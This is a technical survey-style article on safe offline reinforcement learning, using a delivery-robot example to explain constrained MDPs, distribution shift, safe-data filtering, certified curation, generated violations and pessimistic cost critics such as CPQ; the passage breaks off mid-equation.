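# Distribution correction and pessimism in safe offline reinforcement learning

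## Learning a constrained policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical feedback. Usually the program learns by trial, repeatedly acting, observing what follows and adjusting its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must work out a better way of acting using only a log of decisions that people or other programs made earlier. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the new way of acting to keep some measured harm, such as collisions, speeding or damage to equipment, below a limit.

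Learning from a fixed dataset suits tasks where trials would be dangerous or expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use medicine as one example. Treatment histories show what physicians chose, and no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, a narrow and crowded waterway. Learning by trial and error there would risk collisions, but transponders already record the position, speed and heading of every vessel that carries one.

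A state describes the situation when a decision is made, and an action is one of the options available in that state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and produces two numbers: a reward, whose total the policy should maximize, and a cost, which measures harm. A trajectory is a full run of states, actions, rewards and costs, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

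### The delivery example

A robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. At the depot it chooses between a long route and a short one. The short route passes a crossing, where the robot either slows down or speeds through. The operator has a log of 100 trips.

| Kind of trip | Trips in the log | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Short route, slowing at the crossing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
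| Short route, speeding through the crossing | 40 | 12 | 1 |

Later steps count as much as earlier ones, and the operator will accept an average cost of at most 0.1 per trip, or one speeding trip in ten.

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. Here it took the short route half the time and sped through the crossing on 40 of the 50 occasions it got there (80%). With a real log, these probabilities may be unknown. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that one or more unknown policies collected the data. Behaviour in such a log is typically uneven, and the problem statement in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) specifies a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories.

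### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. The task is

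$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le \kappa .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for DSRL, the field's standard collection of test datasets, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form.

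Many other papers multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that sums over endless trajectories stay finite. A limit on the discounted cost is no longer a limit on the number of violations, because later violations count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start.

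For the robot, the simplest thing to try is to copy the log. A policy that reproduces the logged frequencies earns

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 12 = 7.8$$

per trip, at a cost of $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, four times the limit. The best policy looks quite different. The long route earns less than slowing on the short route and is no safer, so it drops out. If the robot always takes the short route and speeds with probability $p$, it earns $10 + 2p$ at cost $p$. The limit allows $p = 0.1$, which gives a reward of 10.2. The constrained optimum therefore beats the log on reward by 2.4 per trip while cutting its cost to a quarter.

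This optimal policy is random, so at the same crossing the robot sometimes slows and sometimes speeds. Limits on averages routinely produce such policies. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a similar result for problems with a fixed number of steps. The robot faces one constraint, so it needs at most one extra action, which here is speeding.

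A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two objectives into one, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. An algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit. At the crossing, speeding is worth $12 - \lambda$ and slowing is worth 10, so the two tie at $\lambda = 2$. The robot should always speed if $\lambda$ is below 2 and always slow if it is above 2. At exactly 2, any mix of the two is equally good under the combined objective, and only the cost limit fixes the share of speeding at 10%.

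### A limit on the average, or a rule for every state

An average limit does not restrict how the cost is distributed across trips. Ten speeding trips in a hundred satisfy a limit of 0.1, and so would ninety-nine clean trips and one with a cost of 10. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this kind of limit a soft constraint. They argue that it is unacceptable in safety-critical industry because any positive limit leaves some chance of a violation. They propose a hard constraint instead, which applies at every state, so that no step of any trajectory may break the rule. For the robot, this forbids speeding. The best remaining policy takes the short route and always slows, which earns 10 per trip, 0.2 less than when the robot may speed on one trip in ten.

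Randomizing over actions doesn't help under the hard rule, because every action the policy might take has to be safe on its own. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains why for problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Mixing a violating action with a safe one can repair the average at the current step, but whenever the policy draws the violating action, the violation still occurs one step later.

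State-wise safety also has to look ahead. A car that is ten metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour has not yet hit anything, but no braking or steering will save it. Brahmanage and Kumar call such a state unrecoverable. Its opposite is a feasible state, one from which some policy can avoid every future violation. To make this exact, let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. The quantity

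$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

is the worst violation on the way ahead under the policy that makes it smallest, and $s$ is feasible when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. In an infeasible state the constraint demands the impossible, so Zheng and colleagues change the objective there, from earning reward to keeping the violation as small as possible.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates its problem as a CMDP with $\kappa = 0$. In theory, this leaves no room for violations, because costs are never negative and their expected total must be zero. But a learned estimate of total cost has some error and almost never equals exactly zero, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the set of acceptable policies is very hard to determine. The function $h$, by contrast, can be negative, which leaves a margin. Keswani and colleagues set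 it to −1 in states without cost and to 25 in states with cost.

Several other rules lie between the two, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sort them into seven common types in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One type limits the probability that a trajectory contains any violation. That probability never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number guarantees the same limit on the probability. For the robot the two are equal, because a trip contains at most one speeding event. Another type requires the total cost of every trajectory to stay within the limit. Because a speeding trip has a cost of 1, the operator's limit of 0.1 would then permit no speeding, whereas as a limit on probability it permits speeding on up to 10% of trips.

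Whether to limit average violations or forbid them entirely depends on the harm. Speeding, wear and energy use add up, and an operator can reasonably set an acceptable average level for them. A collision with a person is harder to treat this way. Zheng and colleagues concede that the strict constraint makes policies more conservative and lowers their reward, and in unpredictable environments there may be states where no policy can guarantee zero violations.

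### Values, critics and visits

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know where an action leads, beyond its immediate reward and cost. A value function supplies this. The cost value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total cost from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards; $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the same quantity averaged over the policy's own choice of action in $s$. Reward has the matching pair $Q_r^{\pi}$ and $V_r^{\pi}$. These values obey a recursive equation,

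$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[ Q_c^{\pi}(s',a') \right],$$

in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. To apply the right-hand side to a current estimate and obtain a new one is a Bellman backup. With $\gamma$ below 1, repeated backups converge on the true values of $\pi$.

The delivery example needs only one backup, with $\gamma = 1$. At the crossing, speeding has cost value 1 and slowing has cost value 0. Because a cost value depends on what is assumed to happen next, taking the short route from the depot has a cost value of 0.8 under the behaviour policy, which speeds 80% of the time, but 0.1 under the best policy, which speeds 10% of the time.

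In large problems, a neural network called a critic approximates these values. A safety critic predicts future harm. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to estimate the probability that a robot would eventually fall or drop an object. Their backup assigns 1 to a failure state and otherwise uses the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Critics for state-wise rules replace the sum of costs with a maximum. Ignoring discounting, the backup used by Keswani and colleagues takes the larger of the current violation $h(s)$ and the worst violation the critic predicts from the next state onward.

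A second description of a policy counts where it goes. Write $p_t(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$, $t$ steps after the start, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The visitation distribution, also called the stationary or occupancy distribution, is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right].$$

The occupancy measure $d^{\pi}$ records how often policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these frequencies sum to one. The average reward or cost under $d^{\pi}$ equals $1-\gamma$ times the discounted total, so a limit on the total must also be multiplied by $1-\gamma$. For short episodes without discounting, it is easier to count expected visits per episode.

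| State and action | Behaviour policy | Best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | 0.5 | 0 |
| Depot, short route | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crossing, slow | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Crossing, speed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each column sums to the average number of decisions per trip, 1.5 for the behaviour policy and 2 for the best one. Multiplying each count by the cost of its pair and summing gives the cost per trip, which is 0.4 for the behaviour policy and 0.1 for the best one. Both objectives are linear in the visits, so Lee and colleagues can start from a linear program over visitation distributions. The program also requires visits to be consistent, so that the robot reaches the crossing exactly as often as it takes the short route. Dividing the right-hand column by the left gives the visitation ratios that one family of methods learns from the log.

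The support of a distribution is the set of pairs to which it gives non-zero probability. All four pairs lie in the support of the log, and the best policy uses three of them, so the robot can follow that policy using only pairs that appear in the log. In larger problems, the best policy may need pairs that the log does not contain.

### Distribution shift

A learned policy is useful only if it departs from the behavior in the dataset, but the dataset provides poor evidence about what would happen when it does. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as a series of counterfactual queries about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Machine learning models are reliable mainly on inputs that resemble their training data. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the data used to train a model and the situations in which a new policy uses it.

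In the Bellman backup, the state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$ come from the log, but the next action $a'$ comes from the new policy. If $a'$ is an out-of-distribution action, one that appears rarely or never in $s'$ in the data, the critic still estimates its value, with little or no data to support the estimate. The policy then selects the action with the best estimate. Suppose the robot could also cut through a car park, which no logged trip did, and that the networks happen to predict a reward of 13 and a cost of 0. A planner that relied on these predictions would send every parcel that way. Errors that are harmless on average become harmful once an algorithm picks the most favourable one, and later backups spread that error to earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes the gross overestimation of value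 in offline learning to this combination of missing data and maximisation.

Further trials would largely correct the fault, because the robot would try the car park, record what happened and revise the estimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how much depends on that correction. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy to maximise a critic's estimates, on data from a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same stream of data as one of them collected it, and the other did worse in every trial. In another, even with a million steps of data from an expert, the learner soon drifted to actions the expert did not take while its value estimates diverged.

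An algorithm that looks for the action with the least predicted harm will find actions whose harm the safety critic underestimates. Keswani and colleagues give this as their reason for not minimising the critic over all possible actions.

Distribution shift affects states as well as actions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that is given the correct action for every state in the log but still errs with a small probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the log. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner could collect correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

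Even within the support of the data, a policy's estimated cost is less reliable when the policy often takes actions that are rare in the data. The best delivery policy slows at the crossing on 90% of its trips, but the log contains only ten trips that slowed there. If slowing led to a cost of 1 one time in twenty, the policy's expected cost would be $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145$ per trip, well over the limit. The ten logged trips would still show no cost from slowing with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

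### Why an error in cost matters differently

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's reward or cost from data that other policies produced, and it always carries some error. Lee and colleagues observe that this error matters more for cost than for reward. Reward estimates guide the choice among actions, so it may be enough for them to rank the actions correctly. The cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so its absolute size matters.

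The robot example shows this. If the reward estimates are inflated to 9, 15 and 17 instead of 4, 10 and 12, speeding still ranks above slowing and slowing above the long route, so the algorithm learns the same policy as before, with 10% speeding. If the rewards are correct but the critic estimates the cost of speeding at 0.5 when it is really 1, the order of the actions by cost is also unchanged, but the algorithm now chooses speeding on 20% of trips. The true cost is then 0.2, twice the limit. If the critic errs by the same factor in the other direction and estimates the cost at 2, the policy speeds on 5% of trips. It stays within the limit and earns a reward of 10.1, which is 0.1 less per trip than with the correct estimate.

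The contrast is weaker in bigger problems. If the robot passed two crossings, and speeding gained 2 at one and 3 at the other, it should use its whole allowance at the second. To work that out, an algorithm needs the sizes of the reward differences as well as the order of the actions at each crossing. Too much caution about cost can also lose a lot of reward if it rules out a route like the short one altogether. Still, the asymmetry is strong enough to influence how people build these systems. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains its reward critic with a standard offline method and gives only the cost critic a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

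### What to learn from, and how cautiously

An obvious defence against distribution shift is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and many formulations add this as a further constraint. It conflicts with the cost limit whenever the logged behaviour is unsafe. Guo and colleagues prove that the cost of a policy near the behaviour policy is at most the behaviour policy's cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the two and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The extra term makes this bound weaker than their interpretation of it, which is that the learned policy is guaranteed to be at least as safe as the data. For the delivery robot, even an exact match to the behaviour policy would give a cost of 0.4. Liu and colleagues describe trajectories with high reward and high cost as tempting but risky for an offline learner. These make up four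 in ten trips in the robot's log, while the trips most worth imitating make up one in ten.

Every method for this problem must therefore specify which parts of the dataset the policy should learn from and with what weight, and how cautious its estimates should be for behavior that is rare or absent in the dataset.

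## Learning only from safe data

The simplest way to learn only from safe data is to discard every logged trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit and train a policy to imitate the rest by behaviour cloning, which fits the policy's choices in each state to those in the remaining data. DSRL includes this combination of filtering and cloning as a baseline named BC-Safe.

For the delivery robot, the limit of 0.1 rules out the 40 trips with a cost of 1 and leaves 60. Fifty of these took the long route and ten slowed at the crossing, so the cloned policy earns

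$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 10 \times 10}{60} = 5$$

per trip at no cost. It is safe, but it takes the long route five times in six, because most of the safe trips did. Always taking the short route and slowing would earn 10, and even copying the whole log earns 7.8.

A small part of this loss comes from applying a limit on the average cost to each trip separately. The operator would tolerate six speeding trips alongside the 60 safe ones, for an average cost of about 0.09 per trip. Adding them raises the reward only to about 5.6, so most of the loss comes from imitating the long-route trips. Selecting trips for reward helps if the safety filter is applied first.

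| Data that the policy imitates | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Best-rewarded half of the whole log | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| The 60 safe trips | 5 | 0 |
| Best-rewarded half of the safe trips | 6 | 0 |
| Every decision except speeding | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, only the speeding is deleted from the log, rather than the whole trip. This preserves the harmless choice of the short route at the depot, which every speeding trip also contains.

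### Whole trajectories or safe pieces

Cutting trips into pieces works here because the danger begins and ends at the crossing. If the speeding robots had instead left the depot too fast to brake, the trimmed log would still contain their fast departures, and a cloned policy would reproduce them. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compared cloning whole safe trajectories with cloning short safe segments on 15 DSRL tasks. The whole-trajectory clones met the cost limit on 12 tasks, and the segment clones met it on 2.

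A softer alternative keeps all the data and gives safer transitions more weight. Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail, using an imaginary corridor with a safe and a risky action at every step. A trajectory is acceptable only if every action in it is safe. If a fifth of the logged trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely, and each action in the others is safe with probability 0.7, then 76% of the logged actions at every step are safe. The cloned policy chooses each action based only on the current step, so over ten steps it stays safe with probability $0.76^{10}$, about 6%, although more than a fifth of the logged trajectories are entirely safe.

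Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the probability of a safe choice to 98.4% per step, but the chance of an entirely safe run over 100 steps is still only 21%. The weight needed for a given chance of a safe run grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. Cloning only the entirely safe trajectories solves the problem at any length.

The proof applies to weights with a fixed upper bound. Deleting every risky action would also solve the corridor problem, so the evidence against cutting trajectories into pieces comes from the experiments, where costs can arrive long after the actions that caused them.

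### Certifying the selection

BC-Safe requires a label on every trajectory. Certified Safety Curation, which Haroon and Fleming published in September 2026, replaces these labels with two kinds of judgement that take less work. Annotators compare pairs of short clips and mark the safer clip in each pair. They also check 200 randomly drawn trajectories and record whether each exceeded the cost limit.

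The comparisons train a safety value $V(s)$, which depends on the state and ignores the action. Write $V_A$ for the sum of $V$ over the states in clip $A$. Training fits $V$ to the model

$$\Pr(A \text{ safer than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

and each trajectory then receives the average of $V$ over its states as its score. Averaging matters because comparisons between clips constrain only sums. Many different assignments of value to individual states fit the same comparisons equally well.

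Calibration determines how far down the ranking to go. It starts with the top 15% of trajectories, which contain about 30 of the 200 labelled ones, and tests the hypothesis that more than a quarter of this selection is unsafe. If four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe, the method rejects the hypothesis and certifies the selection, because so few would turn up less than 10% of the time if the hypothesis were true. It then lowers the threshold and repeats the test on larger selections, up to the top 70%, until one fails.

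Behaviour cloning trains on the last selection to pass. If the first test fails, the method reports that it has no certificate and trains on a cautious selection, whose size depends on the share of safe trajectories in the labelled sample.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\text{a selection passes and its unsafe share exceeds } \alpha\right] \le \delta,$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$ in the main experiments. The probability refers to the random draw of the 200 trajectories. It holds even if the safety value is poor, because a bad ranking makes certificates rarer without pushing the rate of false ones above $\delta$.

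The guarantee covers only the training set, so the policy's cost can still exceed the limit. In the delivery log, the 60 safe trips plus 20 of the speeding ones would just meet the 25% target, but a policy cloned from them would have a cost of 0.25 per trip, two and a half times the limit. Cloning can also introduce errors. For a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the cloned policies had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20.

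$\delta$ limits the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, but it does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. For a simulated ant robot, fewer than 1% of the draws produced a certificate, and all of them were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reading each certificate alongside an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

The method certified its selection on only four of the 15 tasks, though its policies met the cost limit on twelve. On the other three, cloning the truly safe trajectories also broke the limit, so perfect labels would not have been enough. The comparisons added little to safety, since a classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no labels alone met the limit on eleven tasks. They mainly make it possible to rank trajectories while holding back the labels for the test. All the labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's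 own cost function, so the method's performance with human judges is still unknown.

Certified selections can also help other learners. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a target cost as an input, exceeded the cost limit on both certified navigation tasks when trained on the full data. When retrained on certified selections from all four certified tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs.

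### Synthesising safe data

Filtering can leave very little data. Safe trajectories make up 9% to 52% of the DSRL datasets in Haroon and Fleming's study, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises filtering methods for often discarding much of the data. The trajectories that remain may also be poor examples.

In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) divide the unhelpful data into two types. Tempting data, such as the robot's speeding trips, come from policies that earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Conservative data, such as its long-route trips, come from policies with lower reward and lower cost, and a learner that stays close to these policies earns too little reward.

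If the log covers the desired behaviour, changing the weights can be enough. The delivery operator could give all the weight to the ten trips that slowed at the crossing, but no weights could recover those trips if they were missing from the log. Yao and colleagues found experimentally that reweighting worked on a dataset with broad coverage but failed on a tempting one. OASIS therefore generates new data with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps.

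The diffusion model trains on short pieces of logged trajectories, each with its total reward and cost. To generate new data, it starts from a logged state and produces a sequence of states intended to match a desired reward and cost. A second network infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the rewards and costs. A standard safe offline algorithm then trains on the generated data. The diffusion model is meant to join good parts of different trajectories, such as a fast approach from one and a careful crossing from another.

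The accompanying theorem bounds how far the policy's cost can exceed the limit. The bound is a sum of errors in the generated states, the inferred actions and the policy's fit to the new data, multiplied by $2C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. For $C_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 200, so with a combined error of 0.1 the cost could exceed the limit by up to 20. The theorem also assumes much of what a user would want to establish, namely that some choice of desired reward and cost makes the generated states closely match those of the optimal policy.

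The experimental evidence is better. On tempting datasets for six simulated robot tasks, OASIS was the only method to meet the cost limit on all six. The feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues met it on five, but earned no more reward than OASIS on any of them. On one task, generated data less than 2% the size of the original dataset was enough to train a good policy. However, OASIS takes longer to train, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations are still hard to achieve when the original data are poor.

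*GAS* (2026) returns to real data. It takes the transitions with the highest total reward at each level of total cost and draws a fixed share of its training samples from them. Among the robot's trips with no cost, this would favour the ten slow crossings. This approach avoids the errors of a generative model, but the log must still contain the behaviour to favour.

### The survival instinct argument

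Behaviour cloning copies good and mediocre actions in the proportions found in its data, whereas reinforcement learning can choose the better of two safe actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary offline reinforcement learning is safe without a cost signal if the data contain only safe states.

Many offline algorithms assign a low value to actions that lead outside the data. Under enough of this pessimism, the best-scoring policy is one that remains inside the data over the long run. Li and colleagues prove that such an algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem with the cost

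$$c_\mu(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ lies outside the support of the data} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the data's support covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within that support, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states. Deleting the speeding decisions from the delivery log makes speeding an out-of-distribution action. A pessimistic algorithm would avoid it, compare the two remaining ways to deliver a parcel, and always choose to slow down on the short route. That policy earns a reward of 10 with zero cost, and its reward is twice that of cloning the 60 safe trips.

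The same tendency can make up for a useless reward. Li and colleagues set every reward to zero in a log of mediocre behaviour by a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A policy trained on this log scored 94, compared with 44 for the logged behaviour and 85 for a policy trained on the true reward. Episodes in the log ended when the robot fell, so a policy could stay within the data only by keeping the robot upright. In a running task where every episode had the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

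Requiring that a safe policy can stay within the support is stronger than requiring every logged state to be safe. If an operator halts each trial just before a collision, the log contains no collisions, but a collision may already be unavoidable from its final states. The algorithm must then assign a low value to the unlogged future and propagate it back to the decisions that led there. If the log marks a fall as a valid terminal state, a policy can fall and still stay within the data, so Li and colleagues removed transitions that ended in a fall when they trained on wrong rewards. Their theory does not address the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the support.

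Li and colleagues tested the safety claim on 16 DSRL datasets by removing every transition with a non-zero cost and running two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. ATAC met the cost limit of about 34 per episode on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised method for each task, which used the full data and the costs, met it on seven. Filtering followed by ordinary pessimism is therefore a serious competitor. But the results fall well short of the theorem's guarantee. Even the safest of these policies, trained only on zero-cost data, had a cost of more than 17 per episode. Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism by testing policies in the simulator, which an operator with only logged data could not do.

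### The safety paradox

Methods that estimate cost face a further problem when the log contains no violations. Every recorded cost is then zero, so a safety critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. For the robot, such a critic would assign the same cost to speeding and slowing. Pessimism about unseen actions could still prevent speeding, but it would penalize a harmless new shortcut just as much.

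*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem, called the safety paradox, in online learning, where the policy collects its own data. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the critic has fewer of them to learn from. Its estimates may then get worse, which can make the policy less safe again.

Their analysis concerns a critic that estimates $F = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the first violation. $F$ is close to 1 when a violation is near and close to 0 when it is far away. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $\gamma^N$ over $K$ sampled trajectories, and let $N$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

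$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat F - F|}{F}\right] \le \frac{|\ln \gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu$ rises. Under additional assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that $\sigma$ does not fall. The effect on the bound can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 100$, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 20 give a bound of about 9%, while a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 80 give about 490%.

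A larger bound does not prove a larger error. $\hat F$ is an average of independent samples, so its error approaches zero as $K$ grows, even though the second term of the bound stays the same. The result about $\sigma$ also applies only in states from which the policy will eventually violate the constraint, and where each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the violation closer.

The experiments give more direct support. Feasible dual policy iteration trains a second policy to maximise violations while staying close to the main policy. When more than 95% of recent states are feasible, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the algorithm reweights the samples to correct for the difference between the policies. Across 14 simulated tasks, this method had the lowest average cost and close to the highest return. In most tasks, it collected about ten times as many violations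 as the same algorithm without the second policy. Yang and colleagues compared the critics on four tasks, where the method's errors also clustered more tightly around zero.

The method is intended for simulators, where extra violations do no damage. An offline learner cannot collect extra violations. If a filter has removed the violations from a log, the learner has to restore them, generate substitutes or get the missing knowledge from another source.

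### Generating the missing violations

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces PROCO, which generates costs for logs that contain few or no violations but do contain states from which a violation is inevitable.

The method begins with a written description of the safety rule and of the variables that make up a state. A large language model, instructed to be stricter than the rule, turns this description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. For the delivery robot, the program might label any approach to the crossing above a certain speed as unsafe. The method then checks the program on up to 100 known unsafe samples and on the safe log. The program should flag all of the unsafe samples and a share of the log within a preset range. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries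 again.

PROCO also trains several models on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from logged states, it simulates short continuations under the current policy, with random noise added to the actions, and keeps only those that contain a violation. These simulated violations help train the safety critic. For each simulated step, the critic's training target uses the most dangerous of the models' predicted next states. The reward critic trains only on the original log, and the policy imitates only logged actions.

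The simulation has to predict states unlike those in the log, where learned models are least reliable. Xue and colleagues prove that the critic identifies every infeasible state if the models' predictions always include the true next state, but they acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice. A second theorem allows for model error, but its guarantee weakens as the error and the number of steps to a violation grow. They therefore use strict labelling, which marks states near a violation as unsafe too, so that the simulation needs fewer steps to reach an unsafe state.

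PROCO was tested on 17 tasks, with all unsafe data removed except 100 samples per task, which were used to check the labelling programs. It was combined with three existing methods: FISOR (the feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues), CAPS and LSPC. A policy counted as safe if its cost was at most 10 per episode.

| Method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average normalised reward without PROCO | Average normalised reward with PROCO |
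|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Safety improves greatly, but reward falls sharply. FISOR's average reward drops by almost three quarters, although much of the original reward came from unsafe behaviour. Removing the simulated violations, the strict labelling or the checks on the labelling program made the policies less safe. Longer simulations also reduced safety in navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict.

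The results without PROCO show that methods built around a safety critic can fail badly on safe-only data. Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI and used a stricter cost limit, so their results do not show how well the survival instinct would work on the same data.

When Xue and colleagues gradually restored the unsafe data, FISOR with PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone until all of it was back. Its cost still rose moderately, probably because the policy was now imitating some unsafe actions. Unsafe examples can therefore improve a critic's estimate of danger while making a cloned policy more dangerous, which is a reason to train the critic on them but exclude them from imitation.

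## Deliberate pessimism about actions the data do not show

Optimisation favours actions whose rewards are overestimated or whose costs are underestimated. An offline algorithm that only maximises reward can counter this by lowering its reward estimates for unfamiliar actions. If it must also satisfy a cost limit, it should raise its cost estimates for those actions too.

The reversal affects even small design choices. Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower of the two estimates. *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) does this for reward but not for cost, because the lower of two cost estimates tends to understate the danger. Its method, CPQ, was an early attempt to build caution about unseen actions into a safe offline learner, and it remains a baseline for later methods.

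### How CPQ penalises unseen actions

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, staying within the cost limit conflicted with staying close to the behaviour policy, and this disrupted training. One method that imposed both constraints alternately raised the penalty for each until the reward hardly mattered. CPQ drops the requirement to stay close and instead treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe.

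To find such actions, it trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. This is a pair of neural networks, one that turns an action and its state into a short random code $z$ and one that reconstructs the action from the code. Training keeps the codes of logged actions close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ flags an action when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,q(z \mid s,a)\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0,1)\,\right] \ge d,$$

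where $q$ is the distribution of the action's code, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $d$ is a threshold that the user sets. The test is a heuristic. The network trains only on logged actions, so nothing forces it to give an unlogged action an unusual code.

At each training step, CPQ draws ten actions from the current policy in each sampled state and collects the flagged ones. Write $\nu$ for their distribution, $D$ for the log and $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c$ for the Bellman backup of the cost critic. The critic solves

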